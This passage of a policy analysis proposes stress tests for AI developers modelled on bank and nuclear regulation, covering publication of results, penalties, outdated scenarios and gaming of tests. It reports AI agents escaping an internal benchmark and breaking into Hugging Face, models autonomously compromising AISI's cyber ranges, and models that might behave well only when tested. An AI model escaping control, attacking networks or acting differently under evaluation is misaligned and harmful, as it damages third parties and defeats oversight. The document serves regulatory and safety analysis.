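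| A cyberattack with help from AI | Very little, since attackers may use a model that no bank buys | Whether its safeguards against misuse work |
| AI share prices fall | How much banks and investors have lent it | Whether it would cut safety staff to save money |

The supplier scenario is the most promising. A bank might discover that its contract does not require the developer to report a breach, or that two products it bought as alternatives run on the same model. But the developer itself would not have to prove anything, because companies that the Bank of England does not regulate join its operational tests only as observers and advisers.

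In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. Regulators then oversee those services directly. The Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The first four, designated in July, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not included, although the law firm Lewis Silkin expects more designations, according to its *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

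The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. EU regulators named 19 critical technology companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*).

Google and Microsoft also sell AI models through their cloud services, so the rules may cover an outage of those models, but they are much less likely to cover how Google trains its models.

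Breeden wrote that an AI company could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability. Designation would let regulators examine whether the company's service was reliable and secure enough for banks. But a developer with excellent service could still release a model that helps criminals attack banks. A developer with no customers in finance could also release such a model, without meeting the test for designation.

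## How would results be published, and what would follow a failure?

The Federal Reserve publishes each tested bank's stress test result by name. The NRC publishes how many security exercises at nuclear plants went badly each year, but withholds the details. Bank results help investors compare banks and don't help anyone attack them, whereas a description of the gap in a nuclear plant's defences would be very useful to a terrorist. An AI stress test would produce some results of each kind, so its regulator would need a publication policy for each.

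### Who would learn what

The main options differ in what they tell the people who rely on a developer and the people who might attack it.

| What the regulator publishes | What customers and investors learn | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's result in detail | How close each developer came to the pass line | Which developer is weakest, and perhaps where |
| A bare pass or fail for each developer | Who passed, but not by how much | Which developer to try first |
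| Industry totals | Whether developers as a group are improving | Little, unless there are few developers |
| Nothing, because reports go only to the regulator | Nothing | Nothing, unless a report leaks |

Industry totals work for the NRC because it oversees dozens of plants, but they hide much less when only a few companies take the test. Suppose five developers take part and the regulator publishes only their average containment time, 50 minutes. The four fastest then announce their own times of 20, 25, 30 and 35 minutes. All five times must total 250 minutes and the announced four total 110, so the fifth developer took 140 minutes. The regulator could prevent this by forbidding companies to announce their own results, as American bank regulators do with their confidential ratings of banks.

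Developers already submit confidential reports to the EU's AI Office. Americans for Responsible Innovation also uses confidential reporting in its scenario about a fictional company, Unicorn AI. In the scenario, government evaluators find that Unicorn's new model is better at hacking than the company's own tests showed. The chief examiner sends a letter of findings, and Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan. The matter is settled in a few weeks and never becomes public, though outsiders can read Unicorn's safety framework and some figures for the whole industry.

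This spares the company a scandal over a problem it is already fixing. But nobody outside could tell whether the examiners had been strict, or whether Unicorn had misjudged its models three times in a row. Feldberg thinks bank supervisors should reveal just enough to help investors judge a bank's risks, without undermining confidence the bank deserves or causing a panic. Publishing the test's methods would also make it possible for companies to prepare for them.

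### What investors learned from the bank results

Economists have used event studies to test whether the published bank results gave investors new information. These studies compare how a share price moved after an announcement with how it would normally have moved that day.

The researchers first use earlier data to work out how closely a bank's shares follow the market. Suppose that a bank's shares usually move by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. If the market rises by 2% after the results come out, the bank's shares should rise by about 3%. If they fall by 4% instead, then

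abnormal return = actual return − expected return = −4% − 3% = −7%

If the results contained no news, the abnormal returns should be no larger than on an ordinary day.

Donald Morgan and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York applied this method to the 2009 test. They found that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would need more capital, but not how much they would need. Banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected had lower abnormal returns. Oana-Maria Georgescu and colleagues at the European Central Bank studied the European tests of 2014 and 2016 and also found that prices reacted to the results, more strongly for weaker banks.

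These studies assume that nothing else affected banks' share prices differently at the same moment. That is plausible for a scheduled announcement, although newspapers had reported some of the 2009 results a few days early. The studies also measure only whether investors learned something, not whether publication made any bank safer.

Morgan's finding is a good argument against publishing only a pass or fail. In 2009, investors would have learned little from that and missed the information that was new to them. Outsiders know much less about AI developers' emergency procedures than investors knew about the banks, so even a pass or fail might surprise them.

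Investors have already had one chance to react to news about an AI developer's safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Its shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), by 8% to $99 according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Investors may have liked the caution, or been relieved that the delay was short. An event study could not reveal much about their reaction, because Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days and nobody knew how its shares normally moved.

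Share prices are also a poor guide to the dangers that an AI stress test would look for. A bank's shareholders lose money when it makes bad loans, but if a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the losses fall on patients. A developer's shares might therefore barely move on news of weak security. Customers would probably make better use of the results than investors. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to know that one can shut its model down in 20 minutes and the other needs 140.

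### What could safely be published

The most dangerous detail to publish is usually how the mock attackers got in. If they persuaded a help desk to reset an engineer's password, a real thief could try the same thing the next day. The time a company took to contain the attack is less useful, though a thief who read that it took 140 minutes could estimate how long he would have. Even publishing only that a company failed would show thieves which target is easiest.

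Much of this danger goes away once the developer has fixed the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. An AI regulator could announce at once that a company had taken the test, and publish the score after the company had passed a retest. It would need a deadline for publishing, perhaps six months, or a company could keep a bad result secret by never finishing the repairs. The regulator could keep the exact method of attack secret permanently, but it should tell other developers and cloud companies that might have the same weakness.

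Companies already publish some results in this form. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building a system that finds ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The system had to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Readers can learn something about the safeguards from such a result without learning how to defeat them. However, Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

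Totals are also safe to publish, though they can be hard to interpret. Anthropic said in November that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A reader cannot tell whether that number is reassuring or alarming without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

### What a failing developer might face

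A bank that does badly on a stress test has to hold more capital, and the amount depends on how badly it did. An AI regulator could choose among several penalties, each suited to different failures.

Most proposals rely on delaying release after a failed test. In June, Amodei wanted governments to be able to reverse a release as well as block it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's framework is much weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the federal evaluator could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. An understaffed evaluator therefore could not delay a release for long. Deadlines also attract lobbying. A draft of President Trump's June order would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release, but after industry objections the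 signed version gives it 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Even a short delay in releasing a model is a serious setback, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But delay does little about weak security, since a thief can steal an unreleased model.

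**Restricted access.** The regulator could let the developer release its model to fewer customers, or limit how many agents run at once. The limit could follow from the test result. In the earlier invented example, each agent took two unauthorised actions an hour and the pass line was 500 actions. A developer that needs 40 minutes, or two-thirds of an hour, to stop its agents could stay within the pass line with at most

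500 ÷ (2 × ⅔) = 375 agents

If the company cut its containment time to 25 minutes, it could run 600 agents. This limit is the closest equivalent to a bank's capital buffer, since a weak company can keep operating on a smaller scale and gains something from every improvement. The limit assumes that the agents do not copy themselves. Customers would also dislike having their work stopped at busy times.

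**A compulsory repair plan** would suit almost any failure. The banks that fell short in 2009 all had the same deadlines, but AI developers' faults would vary more, so the regulator would need to set each deadline case by case. Adding a cloud company's missing phone number should take an afternoon, while rebuilding a data centre's security could take a year. Until the repair is finished, the company would need a stopgap, which for Unicorn would be to stop using the new model internally. The regulator should then run the scenario again with some details changed.

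**Higher insurance costs.** If the law required developers to carry insurance for harm to others, insurers could ask for the test results and charge companies with poor results more. Suppose an insurer thinks that a bad result raises the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 1% to 2%. The expected yearly cost would rise from $5 million to $10 million, and the premium would rise by roughly $5 million. That increase would matter little to a company with a stock market value of $1.3 trillion, Anthropic's recent valuation. The insurer would also be guessing at both probabilities, because a stress test does not provide them.

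**A halt to training** makes sense when the danger exists before release, for instance if a developer cannot stop a model that breaks out during training. Mathur reports that under Amodei's November proposal, regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. The regulator would have to say in advance what the company must show to restart. Otherwise a halt meant to last two weeks could continue for as long as officials were worried.

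Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As a smaller step, a regulator could make a company with slow monitoring wait longer.

### What would take the place of the Treasury's money?

Judge argued that supervisors need a way to contain the fallout before they look for weakness in public, and that the Treasury's money provided it in the 2009 test. InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) adds that having public money at stake made it doubly important for the test to be rigorous and transparent.

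An AI regulator without such a tool could find itself in an awkward position if a mock theft showed that a foreign intelligence service could steal the country's most capable model. Announcing the result would invite the theft. Ordering the company to shut the model down would deprive customers of a service they depend on. If the regulator kept quiet and someone stole the model, it would share the blame. An official who foresees these problems has a strong reason to use a less capable team for the mock theft.

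Public money would not help much, because the leading developers can pay for their own repairs. They may lack time and experienced people, particularly when defending against a foreign government. The closest equivalent to public money might be a government security team that could move into the company within days, along with a secure data centre to hold the weights during repairs. Customers would also need protection, such as an agreement that another developer with enough spare computing power would take over essential services.

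All of this would have to exist before the first test. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June dragged on because there was no agreed procedure. Government help also has the same drawback as the bank rescues, because a company that expects it may spend less on its own defences. To discourage this, the government could charge for the team and the data centre, and keep the access limits in force while they were in use.

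### What current rules provide

By August 2026, three American states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

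Californian developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office will publish anonymised summaries each year, so the state has already chosen to publish this kind of information in aggregate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting. Illinois, the third state with such a law, also requires independent audits.

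Under the Californian law, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for hiding its framework or ignoring it. The law sets no minimum standard of readiness, so a developer that published a weak plan and followed it would not be penalized, however badly it would cope with the hospital attack. Audits would help to show whether developers keep their promises, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of their safety and security practices. But the regulator would still have to prescribe a scenario before an auditor could compare companies' readiness for the same emergency.

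The federal government has a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promises:

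- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have their board committees meet by the same January date.

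The auditor's report goes to the company's board, which is best able to order expensive repairs quickly. But none of the four layers involves publishing the findings or sending them to the government, and the only consequence of a bad report is that the company should fix the problem. The accord also sets no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the six companies' reports might not be comparable. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. If they asked every auditor to use the same scenario, the accord would provide a rough private stress test without any new law.

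### Leaving the consequences to the company

Anthropic's own 2023 policy implied that it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how that policy set the protections required at each level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

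Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow these recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defends it and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

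The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applies equally to any penalty a company sets for itself. A developer that failed a stress test while its rivals passed would have the best reason to pause, but also the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic similarly thinks that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations, and that countries should harmonise their rules.

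Anthropic's six-week delay in November is evidence on the other side, since no rule required it. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff. But a company that can pause when it is doing well may find it harder to pause after a bad test result, when a rival is about to release a stronger model.

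Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise in which companies write their own thresholds and the government enforces them. Unicorn would have to stop using its model because its own framework requires it to. The company would have less reason to object, and the rules would fit its business. But Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If a company can revise its thresholds that often, the regulator would have to approve each change, and it should refuse any proposed between a failed test and the penalty.

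## Do prescribed scenarios go out of date too quickly?

When a regulator sets its scenarios in advance, a company cannot change them after a bad result. But the scenarios cover only the dangers their writers knew about. If AI models improve faster than the regulator can rewrite the scenarios, developers will prepare for outdated attacks, and passing the test will give false reassurance. Something similar happened with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

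### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. The 1992 law that created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required the regulator to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) explains why the test did not work.

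OFHEO took ten years to put the test into force. It published proposals in 1996 and 1999 and a final rule in 2001, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002. Each company had to show that it could survive ten years of severe losses and interest rate changes without running out of capital. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

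Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. The last of those quarters ended on 30 June 2008, and on 6 September the government took control of both companies, judging them insolvent. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

One fault was that OFHEO never updated the statistical model it used to predict defaults. It had built the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. For 2007 the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, but about 2% did.

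The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Those prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell by a total of 11%. In the real crash, prices across the country fell by 18%, with no such delay. The delay mattered because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

Frame and colleagues reran the test with each fault corrected. They looked only at 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, and asked when projected losses would have exceeded 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital the law required for guarantees.

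| Version of the test | When projected losses exceed the minimum |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and house prices | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| OFHEO's model, with the real fall in house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Model updated every quarter, with OFHEO's house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with local unemployment, credit scores and other new variables, and OFHEO's house prices | Second quarter of 2007 |
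| The same improved model, with the real fall in house prices | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO could have had the warning in 2007 just by keeping its model up to date. The further gain from using the real fall in prices depends on hindsight, since American house prices had never fallen so far nationally in the period the indices cover. Frame and colleagues therefore think OFHEO was wrong to let prices rise first in its scenario, but they don't blame it for failing to foresee an 18% fall.

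Even the improved test covers only the loans a company already holds. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 would have missed them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, saying any guess about them would be speculative.

An AI stress test would have the same gap if it covered only the models a company has on the day of the test. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had set a record on the research organisation Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A test in June would have given little evidence of whether the company could contain the newer model.

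OFHEO had reasons for not changing its model. The 1992 law required it to make the test public, in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it, and to invite comments on the rule. OFHEO published every equation and parameter. It reasonably wanted the companies to be able to predict their own requirements and investors to be able to check them. But any significant change then required a new proposal, another round of comments, clearance by other agencies and republication. It also risked a fight with the two companies, which spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007.

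### How quickly AI models change

OFHEO's model took several years to become badly wrong. An AI scenario could become outdated much sooner, because it has to make assumptions about what AI models can do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. It updated its results in November 2026. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who takes the figures from The Information. In a year, the length would therefore grow by a factor of

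2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Suppose a regulator writes a scenario today that assumes a model can do a week's work unaided. The next table shows what models could do by the time a company takes the test if progress either continues on trend or slows to a much lower rate, which is invented for comparison.

| Age of the scenario | Length doubles every 3.6 months | Length doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Hassabis's suggested interval for updating tests) | 1.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
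| 12 months (an annual test) | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 24 months (the review interval suggested for the EU Code) | 100 weeks | 4 weeks |

Two years is not unusually slow for regulation. The EU gave its AI Act final approval in May 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the duties on providers of the most capable models until August 2026.

The slower column is there because METR's trend may not apply to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

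METR acknowledges part of the problem in its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The fastest gains have been on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

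Scenarios about cyberattacks will probably go out of date at roughly the faster rate, because it is easy to check whether a break-in has worked. A scenario in which a model gradually manipulates government officials requires more judgement from the model, so it may stay useful for longer.

Past trends may also underestimate the pace of progress. METR spent several weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. If the estimate is right, a regulator relying on the older rate would have expected a year of progress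 at the newer rate to take about two years.

The best example of the problem comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI also spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, without planting a route for the attacker to find.

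According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy range on every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer." AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year, but the models still beat them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

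Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats about the result. The network had automatic defences but nobody monitoring it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models access to internal services from the start. The models might have failed against a real company with a good security team. But these caveats don't account for AISI's surprise. Its staff measure these abilities for a living and knew how they had built the network, yet they still overestimated how long it would last. A regulator writing assumptions into a rule is unlikely to predict more accurately.

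### Was the attack on Hugging Face on anyone's list?

The July 2026 attack began inside OpenAI, when agents escaped during an internal benchmark. They broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours later.

One way to test the objection is to check whether scenarios and lists of dangers written before this event included anything like it. A close match would describe agents escaping from a developer's own test and attacking another company.

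The EU Code of Practice, published a year earlier, covered the general danger, since the risks it requires providers to assess include loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. But it lets each provider decide how events unfold in its scenarios. OpenAI may have written a scenario very like the July attack, though outsiders cannot check because only the AI Office would have seen it.

RAND's Robot Insurgency tabletop exercise came closer in some ways, since its attackers were uncontrolled agents. But the exercise began after the agents had spread around the world, so it would not have prompted a developer to check its test environments. The American and French exercises focused on attacks against AI systems.

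Ortega's incident regime would not have covered the attack if the models were unreleased, and a break-in at one company would normally fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

The lists included the danger, but none of these published scenarios described the event. That is a partial success at best, because a category as broad as "loss of control" would match almost any accident with an AI agent. One attack is also too little evidence to say how often such lists fail to anticipate attacks.

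A scenario with the wrong details could still have helped. If OpenAI had practised for the hospital attack, its staff would have rehearsed noticing rogue agents, finding them all and shutting them down. In July, they would have had more than 30 hours to do this. But the hospital scenario starts with a customer's agents, so staff who had prepared only for that might have watched customers' accounts closely and paid little attention to their own test environment.

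### Ways to keep scenarios current

Writing a new scenario every year, as the Federal Reserve does for banks, would have fixed much of what was wrong with OFHEO's test. For AI, a year may be too long, and it would help if the law let the regulator change a scenario's details without a new rule, as the NRC can for the attackers that nuclear plants must defeat. But frequent changes make results harder to compare. If a developer takes 30 minutes to contain its agents one year and 40 the next, its staff may have become slower or the scenario may have become harder. The regulator could repeat one old scenario each year to find out.

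Preparation also takes time. A regulator can write a discussion exercise in a few weeks, but a realistic network for mock attacks may take as long to build as Zero Energy did. The regulator would have to start on next year's network before it knew the results of this year's test.

Running several scenarios at once helps only if they differ in the right way. Suppose each has a 30% chance of resembling the next real emergency. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of four does so is

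1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

But the same people usually write all four scenarios, so all four may contain the same mistake. OFHEO ran two scenarios every quarter, one with rising interest rates and one with falling rates. Both used the same house price path, which made both too mild. An AI regulator should vary the assumptions it is least sure of. Its scenarios might differ in whether they assume today's models or much stronger ones, and in whether they start in a customer's account or inside the developer's own tests.

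A regulator can choose bolder scenarios for an exercise that companies cannot fail. An AI regulator could run exploratory exercises, like the Bank of England's, on capabilities that no evaluator has yet seen. OFHEO might have learned a lot from an exploratory run with a 20% fall in house prices, without having to change its capital rule. But companies may not try very hard when nothing depends on the result. The regulator could add a pass mark after a trial, preferably of three months, because a year-long trial would use up most of the scenario's useful life.

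It also helps to define a scenario by the harm and leave the technique open. "Twenty hospitals lose their records" will make sense for longer than "a model guesses passwords". In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models a goal and no hints, and they reached it with new techniques that nobody could have listed beforehand.

Scenarios defined by harm still contain numbers that go out of date, especially about speed. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. A company that needs 24 hours to discover an intruder would have caught the first model before it finished, but not the second. The regulator could define the harm in a rule and publish the speed and number of attackers separately, revising them when evaluators report new results. This would take skilled staff, and Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build regulators'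 capacity quickly.

Emergency updates would let a regulator respond to something like the Hugging Face attack within weeks, but the new scenario might copy the last incident too closely. OpenAI improved its alarm after July, and the alarm worked in September, but then the automatic shutdown failed. A developer could have passed an emergency test of whether it notices an escape and still had the September failure, so an emergency scenario should continue until every agent has stopped.

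The regulator should also decide in advance what triggers an update, so that companies cannot lobby against each update. The trigger might be a serious incident at any developer, or a model completing a test sooner than the test's designers expected.

Regulators could prepare some updates before they are needed. According to Fakti, AISI thinks that in 2027 models anyone can download may have cyber abilities comparable to those of the two Astra models. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI has already used one downloadable model, GLM 5.3, to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A regulator could now write a scenario in which an attacker runs such a model on its own computers, where no developer can cut off access. It could then issue the scenario to hospitals and banks as soon as evaluators find a model that can carry out the attack.

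## Would developers, or their models, learn to pass the test?

Even an up-to-date scenario is a poor test if a company can pass by preparing for that scenario alone. Companies can also lobby for an easier scenario. Bank supervisors have long experience of both problems, but AI adds one that banks never posed, which is that a model may behave well only during tests.

### Preparing for the expected scenario

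By 2014 the results of the Federal Reserve's stress test were largely predictable. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared four rounds of published results, starting with 2009. Among banks that took both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were nearly perfectly correlated, so a bank's 2013 result predicted its 2014 ranking fairly accurately.

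This does not prove that banks were gaming the test. American Banker's *The Fed stress tests have become too predictable* attributes the predictability partly to the Federal Reserve's models and the banks' balance sheets having stabilised, and a bank that keeps making the same loans should get much the same result. But investors learn less each year from a predictable test, and banks can more easily work out what the regulator will penalise. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

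Some banks found a way to lower their projected losses without becoming much safer, as Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described in his September 2025 speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. In the late 2010s, these banks began buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that paid out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely.

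Suppose the scenario would cost a bank $20 billion, and the bank pays $30 million for a three-month contract that is worth $5 billion if share prices halve. Its projected loss falls to $15 billion. In a real recession, share prices might take 18 months to halve, and the bank would have to renew the contract several times. Because everyone could see the crash happening, the next three months of cover might cost $1 billion. According to Barr, such hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars before supervisors dealt with them.

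Banks can also make their holdings look better just before the regulator examines them, which is known as window dressing. Risk.net's *How banks game stress tests* describes a leaked memo from May 2018 about a large American bank that wanted to swap shares for bonds with a European dealer around the time of the Federal Reserve's test. Risk.net's *In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything* reports that staff at the European bank thought the swap could benefit both sides, because American and European tests happen at different times of year. One memo cannot show how common such swaps were, but several bankers and regulators acknowledged that there had always been some window dressing.

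*Gaming the test?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, uses confidential data from the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023 to estimate the effect. It compares tested banks with similar untested ones, before and after each test. If the tested banks' capital ratios rose by 0.5 percentage points before a test and the others' rose by 0.3, the estimated effect of the test would be 0.2 points. This assumes that the two groups' ratios would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

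Tested banks improved their capital ratios ahead of the tests, and those that later did badly improved theirs more. One would expect this if weak banks were trying to look stronger. It would be less worrying if they kept the extra capital afterwards.

Regulators also worry that a shared test will push banks into the same assets, so that one shock hits them all. Slides on the same study by Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) report that tested banks' portfolios instead became less similar to other banks', by about 1% before the test and about 2% afterwards. But European banks estimate their losses with their own models, within limits the regulator sets, so they have no official model to copy.

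Letting firms build the models gives them another opportunity to game the test. Central Banking's *Banks tend to game stress tests, Fed economists say* reports that Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs found that banks tend to "model their stress away" through strategic adjustments. AI developers have a similar opportunity under the EU Code of Practice, because they estimate their own risks.

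There is nonetheless a reasonable case that banks have not substantially gamed the American test. Cornett and colleagues compared banks on either side of the size threshold for testing, using data up to 2013. Tested banks paid shareholders less than untested ones in the quarter before the test and more in other quarters, which looks like gaming on a small scale. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that the largest banks were treated more leniently. Citigroup failed in 2014, and its shares fell by 6%. Large banks now hold more than twice as much common equity, relative to their risks, as they did in the financial crisis.

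This record is good evidence that a stress test can still work despite some gaming. However, it comes from years when the Federal Reserve did not disclose important details of its models, so it provides little evidence of what banks would do if they had the full models.

Regulators often want AI developers to prepare for a test, because a company that practises for the hospital attack until it can stop the agents in 20 minutes has become safer. But hiring contractors to sit by the phones during the month of the test is something like buying a macro hedge, since it improves the result without making the company safer afterwards. An examiner could tell the two apart by checking the duty rota for an ordinary month, or by returning without warning and changing the scenario enough that a memorised script would not work.

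### Lobbying over the scenario

The Federal Reserve used to write its stress-test scenarios without public consultation, and it published extensive descriptions of its models but not every detail. Critics argued that the scenarios and models were in effect binding rules, because the results help set banks' capital requirements. American regulators must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, so the critics said the Fed's approach was unlawful. Bank trade associations sued on these grounds in December 2024, according to a 2025 memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

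The Federal Reserve had announced the day before the lawsuit that it would seek comments on its models and scenarios. In September 2025 the parties asked the court to pause the case, and in October the Federal Reserve published its models and proposed new procedures. Under the proposal, it would release each year's proposed scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish the final version by 15 February. It would also seek comments on any model change that moved one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

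Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (Federal Reserve, 2025). She also complained that banks had no way to appeal, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The complaint is serious because a bank could have to hold billions of dollars more based on a calculation it could not check. Banks also said that the uncertainty made them hold extra capital as a precaution. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* adds that academics and other outsiders may notice dangers that supervisors' models miss.

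Barr voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that public comments would act as a "one-way ratchet", because banks would object to anything that raised their requirements and ignore anything that lowered them.

Banks' comments could ratchet capital requirements down even if every comment were correct. Suppose the models contain ten errors, each worth $2 billion of required capital. Five make the requirement too high and five make it too low, so the total is right. If banks point out only the five that make it too high, and the regulator corrects them, the requirement ends up $10 billion too low.

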